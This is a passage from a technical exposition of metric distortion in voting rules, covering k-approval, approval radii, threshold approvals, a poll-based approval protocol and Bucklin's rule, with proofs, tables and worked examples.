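- Under veto, k is m − 1, so Y must be m − 1 as well. With y = 0.99, this fails from 101 candidates onwards.

A quicker test works for most scoring rules. Let x be a position's fraction of the way down the ballot, from 0 at the top to 1 at the bottom. As m grows, the points at each x approach a value g(x), a function Cheng and colleagues call the limit scoring rule. If g takes at least two different values for 0 < x < 1, the expected distortion is constant. If g takes only one value on that interval and it is below 1, the expected distortion is not constant. If that one value is 1, the test is inconclusive and the full inequality is needed.

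| Rule | Limit g(x) for x between 0 and 1 | Expected distortion |
|---|---|---|
| k-approval, fixed k (including plurality) | 0 | grows linearly with m |
| k-approval, k = γm | 1 up to γ, then 0 | constant |
| Veto | 1 | grows linearly with m |
| Borda | 1 − x | at most 16 |
| Harmonic rule | 0 | not constant |

If each voter approves two of 1,000 candidates, a ballot gives the candidate in tenth place the same score as the one in last place, namely 0. Giving half a point to everyone between first and last place would not help, because those candidates would still all receive the same score.

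With representative candidates, Borda has a constant distortion guarantee, but plurality and the harmonic rule do not. Cheng and colleagues lower Borda's guarantee from 16 to 10 for large m. In the worst-case ranking, by contrast, the harmonic rule beats both plurality and Borda. Nauru uses a version of the harmonic rule, known as the Dowdall method, in its elections.

These results are about what happens as m grows, and they matter little when there are few candidates. With five, the bound of m + 1 already limits every rule's distortion to 6.

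### How representative the slate has to be

Parties select real candidates, and people with particular ambitions or opinions put themselves forward, so candidates are not a random sample of the voters. To measure how much this matters with two candidates, Cheng and colleagues drew them independently from a distribution other than the voters'. The best possible bound on the expected distortion of majority vote is then 2, even when voters and candidates lie on a line. When the candidates come from the voters' own distribution, the bound on a line is 4 − 2√2, or about 1.17.

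The damage can be far greater with more candidates. Suppose that 99% of the voters are at 1 and the other 1% are just to the left of 0, while each of 20 candidates is equally likely to come from 1 or from −1. Every voter approves ten candidates. If ten or more candidates come from 1, one of them wins. But in 41% of draws there are fewer than ten, and the voters at 1 must fill their ballots with candidates from −1. If they all include the same one, and the 1% approve that candidate too, the candidate wins with everyone's approval and the ratio is about 199. The expected distortion is about 83, and it grows without bound as the 1% shrinks. Plurality's worst-case bound for 20 candidates is only 39, so plurality has the better guarantee when candidates are drawn this way.

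That slate is extreme because half of its candidates come from a place with no voters. The ball argument still works when the bias is milder. It uses only the average number of candidates outside the ball, so the draws don't have to be independent. If each group's expected share of the slate is no more than λ times its share of the electorate, the term 1/(1 − γ) in the bound becomes λ/(1 − γ). For γ = 1/2, the bound rises from 10 at λ = 1 to 13 at λ = 2.

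The assumption is most natural where people choose from among themselves. *Metric Distortion in Peer Selection* (2025) studies groups in which everyone is both a voter and a candidate, as when colleagues choose a committee. In such a group, the share of candidates outside any ball equals the share of voters outside it. If the group elects one person and each member names half the group, the bound of 10 therefore holds in every election, not just on average.

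Cheng and colleagues suggest that choosing candidates at random in public elections could counter systematic bias in who runs. They see it as a step towards sortition, which fills offices by lot, but acknowledge that randomly chosen people may lack competence. Their model doesn't account for competence, because a candidate's only attribute is a location.

### Other averages over elections

Later work on typical elections mostly uses other measures, and in some models the voting rule makes almost no difference. Frank and Lederer consider impartial culture, in which every ranking is equally likely for every voter, again with the least favourable metric. They show that as the electorate grows, the average distortion approaches 2 + 1/(m − 1) for every deterministic rule whose worst-case distortion is finite, which includes plurality but not k-approval with k ≥ 2.

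Caragiannis and Fehrs (2023), in *Beyond the worst case*, drop the metric and draw each voter's value for each candidate independently from one distribution. They find that for some distributions every voting rule has an average distortion of order m, about as bad as choosing a winner at random. In their example, nearly all the values are zero, so most voters rank the candidates at random, and the ballots don't show which few voters value any candidate above zero. The result doesn't apply to representative candidates, because distances make the voters' costs related.

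Where k does make a difference on average, half the list tends to come out best. An overview titled *Approval Voting* reports results that Weber obtained in 1977 for large electorates in which each voter's values are independent and uniformly distributed. Weber's measure, effectiveness, is the share of the possible gain over a random winner that a rule achieves. Plurality's effectiveness is √(3m)/(m + 1), and the same calculation for k names gives

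√(3m · k(m − k) / ((m − 1)(m + 1)²)).

With 20 candidates this produces the following figures.

| Names per ballot | Effectiveness |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 51% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 85% |
| 15 | 73% |
| 19 | 37% |

Borda reaches 98%. The figures are the same whether voters name k or m − k candidates, and Gehrlein (1981), in *Borda efficiency of constant scoring rules with large electorates*, found the same symmetry under impartial culture. k-approval is most likely to elect the Borda winner when voters name half the candidates. Gehrlein reports the same pattern for the candidate who beats every rival head to head.

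A ballot helps decide between two candidates only if it approves exactly one of them. A random ballot that approves k of m candidates does this with probability 2k(m − k)/(m(m − 1)). With 20 candidates, the probability is 10% for k = 1, 19% for k = 2 and 53% for k = 10.

Ballots that separate more pairs of candidates also make the result reliable with fewer voters. In *Who is in Your Top Three?*, Garg, Gelauff and colleagues (2019) calculated how quickly the probability of a wrong result falls as more people vote. They found that if voters' rankings are noisy copies of one true order, asking each voter for their favourite half of the candidates may be best even for choosing a single winner. They also examined ballots from participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend public money. In one data set, 400 voters identified the eventual winner 80% of the time when each named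 one project and 99.9% of the time when each named two.

However, a rule that settles on its winner with fewer voters does not necessarily produce higher welfare. Garg and colleagues compare only rules that would all elect the same candidate if enough people voted. In the two towns, 2-approval and 50-approval elect different candidates no matter how many people vote, and a larger turnout would only make the small town's victory under 2-approval more certain.

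## Approving every candidate within a given distance

k-approval fixes the number of names on a ballot, so a voter must name k candidates whether she likes ten of them or only one. The alternative is to fix a standard of acceptability and let the number of names vary. Pierczyński and Skowron give each voter an approval radius and assume that she approves every candidate within that distance. The candidate with the most approvals wins, as before.

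On the street in the first section, candidates A, B and C are at 0, 5 and 9. With a radius of 3, the four voters at 1 approve only A, the three at 5 approve only B, and the two at 8 approve both B and C. B, the best candidate, wins with five approvals, but the result depends on the radius.

| Approval radius | Approvals for A | Approvals for B | Approvals for C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | A |
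| 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 | B |
| 4 | 4 | 9 | 5 | B |
| 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 | anyone |

Approving by a fixed distance also works in the line election where 2-approval fails. With any common radius below 2, the 99 voters at o approve only o, who wins by 99 approvals.

### When voters choose their own radii

If each voter may choose her own radius, approval voting can elect the best candidate, o, in every metric election. Suppose each voter approves o and every candidate at least as close to her as o is. Then o gets all n approvals, and a rival can tie with o only if every voter also approves the rival. In that case, every voter is at least as close to the rival as to o, so the rival is just as good.

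The same method works for any other candidate. If every voter approves w and all the candidates closer than w, then w gets all n approvals, even if w is the worst candidate. (If everyone prefers the same rival to w, the two tie.) k-approval can produce these approvals. In the line election with k = 2, it in effect gives the 99 voters at o a radius of 2 and the voter in the middle a radius of 1. So the distortion is infinite if the radii are unrestricted, and a useful guarantee has to restrict them.

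### One radius for everyone

Suppose all voters have the same radius, and let p be the share who approve the best candidate o. Pierczyński and Skowron show exactly how the worst-case ratio depends on p.

| Share p who approve o | Largest possible SC(w)/SC(o) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| above 0, up to 1/4 | (1 − p)/p | 9 for p = 0.1 |
| 1/4 to 1/2 | 3 | 3 for p = 0.3 |
| 1/2 to just under 1 | (2 − p)/(1 − p) | 6 for p = 0.8 |

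There is no finite bound at p = 0 or p = 1. On the street, a radius of 2 gives p = 1/3, and the winner's ratio of 1.6 is below the limit of 3.

The case p > 1/2 has a short proof. Let r be the radius and D the distance between w and o. More than half the voters approve o, and w has at least as many approvals, so somebody approves both and D is at most 2r. The (1 − p)n voters who don't approve o are each more than r away from o, which gives

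SC(o) ≥ (1 − p)nr.

It remains to show that w's social cost exceeds o's by at most nr. If D ≤ r, this is immediate, because no voter is more than D farther from w than from o. If D is between r and 2r, the extra cost depends on the ballot:

- A voter who approves both is at most r from w and therefore at least D − r from o. She pays at most 2r − D extra for w, and there are at most pn such voters.
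- A voter who approves w but not o pays nothing extra.
- A voter who doesn't approve w pays at most D extra. There are at most (1 − p)n of these, since w has at least pn approvals.

The total is at most

pn(2r − D) + (1 − p)nD = n(2pr + (1 − 2p)D).

Since p is above 1/2, the factor 1 − 2p is negative, so the total is largest when D = r, where it equals nr. The ratio is therefore at most 1 + 1/(1 − p) = (2 − p)/(1 − p).

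When p is below 1/2, the same total is largest at D = 2r, where it equals 2(1 − p)nr, and the ratio is at most 3. But when so few voters approve o, w may also be much farther than 2r away, which raises the bound above 3 when p is below 1/4.

### Too few approvals and too many

Take p = 0.1 and ten candidates, each with ten voters at the same address. Nine of the candidates are in one town, spaced slightly more than one radius apart, and w is in another town very far away. Everyone approves only the candidate at her own address, so all ten candidates tie with ten approvals, and w may win the tie-break. Almost all of the total distance from voters to the winner comes from voters who live in the other town. There are 90 of them if w wins and only ten if o wins, so the ratio is about 9. This is the same vote-splitting problem that plurality has, because the radius is too short for the ballots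 to record that 90 voters would rather have any of the nine local candidates than w.

With p = 0.8, the radius is too long. Suppose it is 1, 80 voters are at o, and w is at distance 1 from them. These voters approve both candidates. The other 20 voters are slightly more than 1 from o, on the side away from w, and approve only a candidate at their own location. So o and w tie with 80 approvals each. The social cost is about 20 for o and 80 + 20 × 2 = 120 for w, a ratio of 6. The rule fails here in the same way as k-approval, because the 80 voters give w the same support as o, even though o is perfect for them.

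Between these extremes the ratio still reaches 3. In an example with p = 0.3 and a radius of 1 km, o and 30 voters are at a junction of three roads. Candidate w is 2 km up the first road, and 30 voters just past the halfway point approve only w. On each of the other two roads, 20 voters and another candidate are at the same point, slightly more than 1 km from the junction. Again o and w tie, with 30 approvals each. The social cost is about 30 + 40 = 70 for o and 60 + 30 + 120 = 210 for w.

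### A good radius exists, but the rankings don't reveal it

There may be no radius that puts p between 1/4 and 1/2, because many voters may be at exactly the same distance from o. A tiny increase in the radius can then take p from below 1/4 to above 1/2. Pierczyński and Skowron nevertheless prove that every metric election has some common radius for which the ratio is at most 11/3.

The radius r is set to the smallest value at which at least a quarter of the voters approve the optimal candidate o. If no more than half approve o, the ratio is at most 3. If more than half do, then fewer than a quarter of the voters are closer to o than r, so SC(o) is at least ¾nr. In this case some voter approves both o and the winner w, so the distance D between them is at most 2r, and electing w adds at most 2nr to the social cost. The ratio is therefore at most 1 + 2/(3/4) = 11/3.

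The bound in the last step can be tightened. By the proof for p > 1/2, electing w adds at most nr rather than 2nr, which lowers the ratio in this case to 1 + 1/(3/4) = 7/3. Their choice of radius therefore guarantees a ratio of at most 3 in every election, which matches the best guarantee of any deterministic rule that uses full rankings.

Finding this radius, though, requires knowing which candidate is best and how far the voters are from that candidate. Frank and Peters note that the rankings alone don't identify the radius, and they use a poll of first choices to set the ballots instead.

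The first section's two arrangements of the street with the same rankings show the difficulty. A is at 0 and B and C are at 5 in both. A radius of 2.5 elects the best candidate both times, but through different ballots:

- With A's four voters at 2.5 and the other five at 5, A's voters approve everyone and the others approve only B and C, who get nine approvals each to A's four.
- With A's voters at 0 and the others at 2.5, A's voters approve only A and the others approve everyone, so A gets nine approvals to five each for B and C.

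An official who sees only the rankings can't tell which candidates each voter should approve, but the voters can if they all understand the radius in the same way. A shared understanding is plausible when they are choosing between library sites and the radius is ten minutes' walk, but political opinions have no comparable unit of distance.

### Electing the most widely acceptable candidate

So far, the best candidate has been the one with the lowest total distance to the voters. Pierczyński and Skowron consider a second goal, because it is often unclear whether an election should find the candidate voters rate most highly or the one with the most supporters. Under this goal, each voter accepts the candidates within a certain distance, and the best candidate is the one the most voters accept. A rule's acceptability-based distortion is the largest possible difference between the share of voters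 who accept the best candidate and the share who accept the winner. If 90% accept the best candidate and 30% accept the winner, the difference is 0.6.

They use a difference because every rule they tried had an infinite worst-case ratio. Approval voting has zero loss by this measure if voters approve exactly the candidates they accept. A rule that uses only rankings can't do as well, even with two candidates. For example, the candidates could be at 0 and 3, with voters accepting anyone within distance 2 and 51 of 100 voters preferring the first candidate.

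| Position of the 51 | Position of the 49 | Accept the first candidate | Accept the second candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 51 | 100 |
| 0 | 2 | 100 | 49 |

The rankings are the same in both rows, so a deterministic rule elects the same candidate in both. In one of the rows, about half the voters do not approve of that candidate.

Plurality loses a share of at most (m − 1)/m if every voter accepts somebody, because its winner is then accepted by everyone who ranks it first, which is at least n/m voters. The vote-splitting election with five candidates reaches this limit. If voters accept every candidate within distance 1, the 20 voters at the midpoint accept all five candidates, while the 80 at the crowded point accept the four candidates there but not w. All 100 voters accept o and only 20 accept w, so electing w loses 80%.

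k-approval can lose everything. In the line election with the same standard of acceptability, all 100 voters accept o. Only the voter in the middle accepts w, who nevertheless wins under 2-approval, and the loss is 99%. With more voters at o it gets as close to 100% as we like.

The k-approval rule fails on this approval-based measure because voters must name k candidates even if they accept fewer. The 99 voters at o, for example, accept one candidate but have to name two, so their second vote goes to a candidate they don't accept. Nearly all of a k-approval winner's votes can therefore come from people who don't accept the winner, whereas a plurality vote always goes to a candidate the voter accepts.

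The failure cannot occur if every voter accepts at least k candidates. Each voter then approves only candidates they accept, and the winner appears on at least k/m of the ballots, so the loss is at most 1 − k/m. With 20 candidates and voters who each accept five or more, the loss under 5-approval is at most 75%, while under plurality it can still reach 95%.

Some rules with good distance guarantees do badly here, as the worst cases for five candidates show.

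| Rule | Largest share of voters lost |
|---|---|
| Plurality, Borda | 80% |
| Ranked pairs, Schulze | 80% |
| STV | 94% |
| k-approval (k = 2, 3 or 4), Copeland | 100% |

STV does worse than plurality because its winner may start with very few first choices. A candidate's votes can at most double in each round, since the eliminated candidate had no more votes than they did. With five candidates, votes can double four times, so the winner may start with only a sixteenth of the first choices, and those voters may be the only ones who accept the winner. Copeland's rule can elect a candidate whom only two voters accept, even when a rival is acceptable to all, if majorities prefer each of three candidates to the next in a cycle. Ranked pairs and Schulze's rule reach a loss of 80% of the electorate only if such a cycle includes all five candidates. If one candidate beats every rival head to head,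 these two rules lose at most half the electorate, and no rule based on rankings can guarantee a smaller loss.

### Threshold approvals and distances between candidates

A voter can also judge distances relative to that of her nearest candidate, which requires no common unit. In *Improved metric distortion via threshold approvals* (2025; conference version 2024), Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues ask each voter to approve every candidate who is at most τ times as far from her as her nearest candidate. Officials choose the factor τ. If τ = 2 and her nearest candidate is 3 km away, she approves everyone within 6 km.

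If officials know the distance between every pair of candidates, they can use these ballots to guarantee a distortion of 1 + √2, or about 2.41, without a lottery or the voters' rankings. For each candidate c, they add up the distances from c to the nearest candidate on each ballot. They then elect the candidate with the lowest total.

On the original street with τ = 2.41, each voter approves only her favourite, and the totals are as follows.

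| Candidate | 4 ballots for A | 3 ballots for B | 2 ballots for C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 15 | 18 | 33 |
| B | 20 | 0 | 8 | 28 |
| C | 36 | 12 | 0 | 48 |

B wins, from exactly the ballots that elect A under plurality.

To prove the guarantee, split each voter's trip to w into two legs, first to the approved candidate nearest to w and then on to w. Because w has the lowest total, the second legs add up to no more than the corresponding distances from the ballots to o. So w's social cost is at most the sum, over all voters, of the first leg plus the distance from the ballot to o. A voter contributes to this sum in one of two ways:

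- If she approves o, the distance from her ballot to o is zero. Her first leg is at most τ times the distance to her favourite, and so at most τ · d(i, o).
- If she doesn't approve o, her favourite is closer than d(i, o)/τ. Her first leg is then shorter than d(i, o), and the distance from her favourite to o is less than (1 + 1/τ) · d(i, o). The two add up to less than (2 + 1/τ) · d(i, o).

The distortion is therefore at most the larger of τ and 2 + 1/τ, which are equal at τ = 1 + √2. Approvals are less informative when τ is larger. When τ ≥ 3, no deterministic rule can guarantee a distortion below 3, because every voter may approve every candidate.

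Anshelevich and colleagues also work out what officials can guarantee with other combinations of information.

| What officials know | Lowest distortion in any metric space | Lowest distortion on a line |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold approvals only | of order n | of order n |
| Threshold approvals and rankings | between 2.41 and 3 | 1.83 |
| Threshold approvals and distances between candidates | 2.41 | 2 |
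| All three | between 2 and 2.41 | 1.83 |

The first row assumes there can be as many candidates as voters. In the bad example, each voter shares a location with a different candidate and approves nobody else. With few candidates, officials can set τ = 1, which reduces the ballot to a first choice and gives plurality's distortion of 2m − 1. Without the approvals, the best deterministic guarantee is still 3, even with full rankings and the distances between candidates.

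The rule that achieves a distortion of 1.83 on a line first uses the rankings to narrow the field to the median voter's favourite and one of the two candidates next to that favourite. It then counts voters who approve both finalists once and all other voters about 2.41 times. This gives more weight to voters who care which finalist wins. Neither a ranking nor a k-approval ballot records whether a voter cares.

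Officials are most likely to know the distances between candidates when the candidates are sites for a building. If the candidates are politicians, officials would have to infer the distances from published positions, and an error could change the winner.

The proof also relies on voters approving everyone within the threshold, because it treats a missing approval as evidence that the candidate is far away. The same issue arises in *Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities* (Abbaszadeh, Ansarifar and colleagues, 2026), where voters rank the candidates and mark the places where they strongly prefer one to the next. If marking is optional, the best possible distortion stays at 3, since voters may mark nothing. If voters must mark every strong preference, it can fall below 3, though sometimes only slightly. For example, if a strong preference means being at most half as far from one candidate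 as from the next, no deterministic rule can guarantee a distortion below about 2.88 with ten candidates.

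## Choosing the number of approvals from voters' first choices

Where voters share no unit of distance, a poll of first choices can replace a common approval radius. In the protocol that Frank and Peters published in August 2026, officials pick a poll fraction κ between 0 and 1, and a poll counts how many voters rank each candidate first. Each voter then approves candidates in order of her ranking until those she has approved together hold at least a share κ of all first choices. The candidate with the most approvals wins.

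Suppose κ is 0.4. A voter whose favourite polls 45% approves only that candidate. A voter whose first three choices poll 5% each and whose fourth polls 30% approves all four, because the first three total only 15% and the fourth brings the total to 45%. Both ballots are sincere, since neither voter skips a candidate they prefer to one they approve.

Frank and Peters give an example with five voters, five candidates and κ = 1/2, so each ballot has to cover at least three of the five first choices. Candidate a has two first choices, b, c and d have one each, and e has none.

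| Voter | Ranking | Running total of first choices | Approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, c, b, d, e | 2, 3 | a, c |
| 2 | a, d, b, c, e | 2, 3 | a, d |
| 3 | b, a, c, e, d | 1, 3 | b, a |
| 4 | c, b, e, d, a | 1, 2, 2, 3 | c, b, e, d |
| 5 | d, b, a, e, c | 1, 2, 4 | d, b, a |

Candidate a wins with four approvals, ahead of b and d with three each. Yet b would beat a, c and d head-to-head by three votes to two, and every voter prefers b to e. So the protocol can fail to elect a candidate who beats every rival. With κ = 0.38, two first choices are enough, and a and b tie with three approvals each.

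This rule does well in the elections that were worst for plurality and for 2-approval. In the line election, o has 99% of the first choices, so the 99 voters who rank o first approve only o. The voter in the middle has to go all the way down her ranking to reach κ, so she approves o too. In the vote-splitting election, where five candidates have 20% of the first choices each, every voter approves two candidates when κ = 0.38, which is enough to defeat w.

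### A guarantee of about 4.24

Frank and Peters prove that the protocol's distortion is exactly the larger of

(2 − κ)/κ and (3 − κ)/(1 − κ).

As κ rises, the first term falls and the second grows. They are equal at κ = (3 − √5)/2 ≈ 0.382, where both are 2 + √5 ≈ 4.236. At κ = 1/2, the distortion is 5.

The proof first shows that the winner's approval score is at least κn. The candidates on any ballot together hold at least a κ share of the first choices, so a randomly chosen voter's favourite appears on that ballot with probability at least κ. This favourite therefore has at least κn approvals on average, and the winner has at least as many as this average.

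If everyone who approved w preferred w to o, the supporting share would be at least κ and the bound 2/s − 1 would finish the proof. But some voters approve both, and perhaps nearly all of them prefer o. To deal with them, Frank and Peters borrow an idea from Munagala and Wang's *Improved Metric Distortion for Deterministic Social Choice Rules* (2019), whose rule has the same constant of 4.236. Voter i dominates voter j if there is some candidate c such that i likes w at least as much as c, and j likes c at least as much as o. The argument for Plurality Matching then gives

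d(i, w) ≤ d(i, o) + 2d(j, o).

There c was j's favourite, but the argument needs only that j is at least as close to c as to o. The dominated voter's distance has a limit too. She can reach w by way of o and i, which gives

d(j, w) ≤ 3d(j, o) + 2d(i, o).

Now sort the voters by what they did with w and o.

- Those who approve w but not o prefer w, so they are no farther from w than from o.
- Those who approve o but not w dominate everyone who approves w but not o, with w itself as the candidate c. Since w won, they are no more numerous than the voters they dominate.
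- A voter who approves both would have stopped before w if the candidates she ranks above w held κn first choices. So they hold fewer, and more than (1 − κ)n voters have a favourite whom she likes no better than w. She dominates all of those voters.
- Everyone who approves w dominates everyone who approves neither. The names on the second voter's ballot hold at least κn first choices, while w and the candidates whom the first voter ranks below w hold more than (1 − κ)n. The two sets must share a candidate, who serves as c.

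Every voter outside the first group now gets a partner, or fractions of several partners. She dominates her partner or, if she approved neither candidate, her partner dominates her. Either way her distance to w includes twice her partner's distance to o. Suppose nobody is a partner to more than t + 1 voters in total, and nobody who approved neither candidate is a partner to more than t. (The second limit is lower because such a voter's own distance to o already counts three times.) Adding up all the inequalities gives

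SC(w) ≤ (3 + 2t) · SC(o).

Two possible shortages of partners limit how small t can be. When κ is small, as few as κn voters may approve w, and they may have to serve as partners for the other (1 − κ)n, which requires (t + 1)κ ≥ 1 − κ. When κ is large, a voter who approves both may dominate only (1 − κ)n others, and nearly the whole electorate may need partners from that group, which requires (t + 1)(1 − κ) ≥ 1. Frank and Peters use Hall's theorem, a standard condition for such assignments to exist, to show that meeting both requirements is enough. So t is the larger of (1 − 2κ)/κ and κ/(1 − κ), and substituting these into 3 + 2t gives the two terms of the bound.

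### Elections that reach the bound

With a small κ the protocol fails much as plurality does. Suppose κ = 0.2 and there are 100 voters. 79 voters and 79 candidates are at one point, with each candidate the favourite of one voter, and another candidate, w, is at distance 2. The other 21 voters are halfway between that point and w, and rank w first. Since w has 21 first choices, these voters approve only w. Each of the 79 voters approves 20 of the candidates at their point, and if their rankings rotate, each of those candidates gets 20 approvals. So w wins with 21. The social cost of w is 21 + 158 = 179, while that of any other candidate is 21, so the ratio is about 8.5. With more voters the ratio approaches (2 − κ)/κ = 9.

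A large κ causes the same problem as k-approval, because voters have to approve candidates they would rather not elect. In an example with κ = 1/2 and 100 voters, w is at distance 2 from o.

| Voters | Ranking | Distance to o | Distance to w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | o, w, then the rest | 0 | 2 |
| 51 | a favourite of her own, o, w, then the rest | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | w, then the rest, with o last | 1 | 1 |
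| Total over all 100 | | 52 | 250 |

The 48 voters at o have covered only 48 first choices when they get to w, and the next 51 voters have covered only 49. Both totals are below 50, so all 99 of these voters approve w. The last voter also approves w, but she reaches 50 before she gets to o, so w wins by 100 approvals to 99. The ratio is 4.8, and it approaches 5 as the electorate grows.

In this election 99 of the 100 voters prefer o to w, and a supporting share of 0.01 would by itself allow a ratio of 199. The protocol keeps the ratio lower because voters who rank o first approve w only if o gets fewer than half the first choices, and here the other 51 voters are some distance from o.

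### Polling errors and the work for voters

Polls are never exact. Let ε be the poll's largest error in the combined share of the top part of any voter's ranking, wherever the ranking is cut. Frank and Peters prove that the distortion is then at most the larger of

(2 − κ)/κ and (3 − κ − ε)/(1 − κ − ε),

provided κ + ε is below 1. With κ = 0.382, an error of 5 percentage points raises the guarantee from 4.24 to 4.52, and an error of 10 points raises it to 4.86. Officials who expect an error of 10 points can do slightly better with κ = 0.353, which guarantees 4.66. Only the second term gets worse, because the proof needs true first choices in just one place, to count the people dominated by a voter who approves both w and o. The other steps work for any set of shares that add up to 1.

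To keep the error within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to poll

ln(2nm/δ)/(2ε²)

randomly chosen voters. For a million voters, ten candidates, an error of 5 points and 95% confidence, that comes to about 4,000 people. The size of the electorate matters little, since a hundred million voters would require only about 900 more. With so few candidates the formula is also generous. Ten candidates form only 1,024 different sets, and controlling the error for each set takes a poll of about 2,100, however many people vote. But these figures assume a truly random sample that answers honestly.

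A much smaller poll can also be useful. If officials poll one person, every voter approves each candidate from her own favourite down to that person's favourite, who therefore gets everyone's approval. Ties aside, this is random dictatorship, whose expected distortion is below 3. For samples of any size, Frank and Peters prove that the winner's expected social cost is at most 1 + 2(t + 1)(2 − r/n) times the optimum, where r is the number of people polled. With κ = 0.382, this bound is never more than about 7.5. They conjecture that the true limit is 4.24 for every sample size, which is consistent with the one-person case.

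A voter can follow the protocol without ranking all the candidates. Finding her favourite takes m − 1 comparisons. To find where her approvals end, she can compare everyone with one middling candidate, add up the poll shares of those she prefers to that candidate, and repeat this on only the part of the list where the total crosses κ. If she chooses the middling candidates well, the number of comparisons grows in proportion to m, whereas a full ranking takes on the order of m log m. Ebadian and colleagues had asked whether a number of comparisons proportional to m could achieve constant distortion when no question depends on other voters' answers. The protocol doesn't settle this, because its second round depends on the poll. Frank and Peters report that the best known distortion for a single round is of order log m.

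### What the protocol implies for a fixed k

If every candidate is the first choice of equally many voters, any k candidates together receive a share k/m of the first choices. Under the protocol with κ = k/m, every voter then names k candidates, which is k-approval. The distortion of k-approval is therefore finite in this case, at most the larger of 2m/k − 1 and (3m − k)/(m − k). The table gives the figures for 100 candidates.

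| Names per ballot | 2m/k − 1 | (3m − k)/(m − k) | Guarantee for even first choices | Ratio in a bad election |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 199 | 3.02 | 199 | 199 |
| 10 | 19 | 3.22 | 19 | 19 |
| 38 | 4.26 | 4.23 | 4.26 | 4.26 |
| 50 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4.81 |
| 90 | 1.22 | 21 | 21 | 17.5 |

The bad elections in the first three rows are the circular ones that limit ranked lists, where everyone's list starts one candidate further round the circle. Since no deterministic rule can beat 2m/k − 1 in those elections even if voters rank their k names, putting the names in order would not improve the guarantee for k up to 38. The last two rows adapt the election with 48 voters at o. Replacing o with 48 candidates at the same point, one for each voter there, evens out the first choices and leaves the costs at 52 and 250. (Any κ slightly above (k − 1)/m produces the same ballots as k/m, so the guarantees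 for 50 and 90 names can come down to about 4.92 and 19.2.)

The even case also limits what cleverer uses of the poll could achieve. Suppose voters cast sincere ballots, and any two voters approve the same number of candidates whenever the poll shares down their rankings are the same. If all candidates poll equally, every voter must then have the same k. The bad elections show that the ratio can be at least the larger of 2m/k − 1 and (3m − k)/(m − k + 2). As the number of candidates grows, the best choice of k approaches 0.382m, and Frank and Peters conclude that no protocol of this kind can guarantee less than 2 + √5. The bound is weaker with few candidates. For ten, the same elections rule out only guarantees below about 3.57.

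None of this protects k-approval when first choices are as uneven as in the line election.

Using k-approval regardless amounts to running the protocol on a false poll that gives every candidate a share of 1/m. The proof shows how much harm the false poll can do. Let h be the largest share of first choices held by the first k − 1 names on any ballot. If h is at least k/m, the distortion of k-approval is at most the larger of

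2m/k − 1 and (3 − h)/(1 − h).

In the line election h is 0.99, which makes the second term 201, just above the actual distortion of 199. With 100 candidates and k = 38, distortion is guaranteed to be at most 5 if the first 37 names on any ballot together hold no more than half the first choices, and at most 11 if they hold up to 80%. So a fixed k is dangerous when some voters have already named nearly all the popular candidates and still have space on their ballots. If two candidates share 90% of the first choices, any voter who ranks those two highest is in that position once k reaches 3.

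### Bucklin's rule raises k until enough voters agree

Another way to avoid forcing extra names on voters is to start with k = 1 and increase it only when necessary. Bucklin's rule, which the 2012 paper *Control Complexity in Bucklin, Fallback, and Plurality Voting* traces to James W. Bucklin, has voters rank the candidates. Officials first count only the first choices.

If no candidate has a majority of first choices, the second choices are added, then the third, until some candidate has a majority. The winner is a k-approval winner for the smallest k that produces a majority. In the line election, the count stops at k = 1, where o leads by 99 votes to 1.

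*Complexity of Manipulation, Bribery, and Campaign Management in Bucklin and Fallback Voting* (2013) explains that if several candidates pass a majority in the same round, the one with the most votes wins under the original Bucklin rule, but they all tie under the simplified version. The majoritarian compromise requires only half the voters instead of more than half, and fallback bargaining lets officials choose any quota. Fallback voting is a hybrid with approval voting in which people rank only the candidates they approve, and the most approved candidate wins if nobody reaches a majority. If everyone approves only a favourite, that last step is plurality, which has a worst-case distortion of 2m − 1.

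Anagnostides and colleagues arrived at nearly the same rule by asking how voters might coordinate over a series of polls. On each day of an exploration phase, every voter names the best candidate she hasn't yet named. Afterwards, everyone supports the first candidate to get votes from half the electorate. They proved that the winner's distortion is at most 11.

Their argument uses distances directly. Let D be the distance between w and o, and suppose more than half the voters are within D/5 of o. Each of these voters is at most 4D/5 from any candidate within 3D/5 of o and at least 4D/5 from w, so, ties aside, she names all those nearby candidates before w. Any candidate that one of these voters prefers to o is also within 3D/5 of o. So by the time any of these voters names w, all of them have named o, and o reaches half the electorate before w can. If w wins, then, at least half the voters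 are farther than D/5 from o, so SC(o) is at least nD/10. Electing w instead of o adds at most nD to the social cost, so the ratio of SC(w) to SC(o) is at most 11.

Frank and Peters lower this to 5 by reusing the proof for their own protocol. Suppose w reaches the quota when officials count the first r names. The proof sorts the voters by whether w is among their first r names and whether o is among their first r − 1. Since o hadn't reached the quota a round earlier, more voters have only w than only o. A voter with w among her first r names dominates everyone who doesn't have o among the first r − 1. The first voter ranks at least m − r + 1 candidates no higher than w, and the second ranks at least r no lower than o. These sets have at least m + 1 members in total, but there are only m candidates, so some candidate is in both. The rest of the proof is unchanged. A quota of κn gives the same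 guarantee as a poll fraction of κ. The guarantee is 5 for a majority and 4.24 for a quota of 38.2%.

The bound of 5 is nearly exact even for small electorates. With 100 voters, a variant of the earlier bad election gives Bucklin's rule a ratio of 4.96. Kalayci, Kempe and Kher had proposed a more elaborate version of the rule in 2024, which adds a head-to-head vote against a second candidate, and proved a bound of 44.

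The theorem also gives a bound for ranked lists of k names. The average candidate appears on a share k/m of the lists, so some candidate always reaches a quota of kn/m by the end of the lists. Fallback bargaining with that quota therefore guarantees a distortion of at most the larger of 2m/k − 1 and (3m − k)/(m − k). When k is at most 0.382m, the first term is larger and equals the lower bound for ranked lists, so it is the lowest possible distortion for such lists. For k = 2, this condition means at least six candidates, which is also where Sun and Zhu's formula m − 1 starts to apply.

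With 20 candidates and ranked lists of five, distortion is at most 7, compared with 19 when using only the first two names. With lists of eight or more, a quota of 38.2% guarantees a distortion of at most 4.24. Anagnostides and colleagues proved a bound of 13 for lists of ten.

One round of unordered ballots is not enough for any of this, because officials have to know who would have reached the quota with shorter lists. They need either rankings or a new round of voting each time k rises. If they have full rankings, Plurality Veto guarantees a distortion of at most 3, but Bucklin's rule is easier to explain and count.

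### Voters who respond to front-runners

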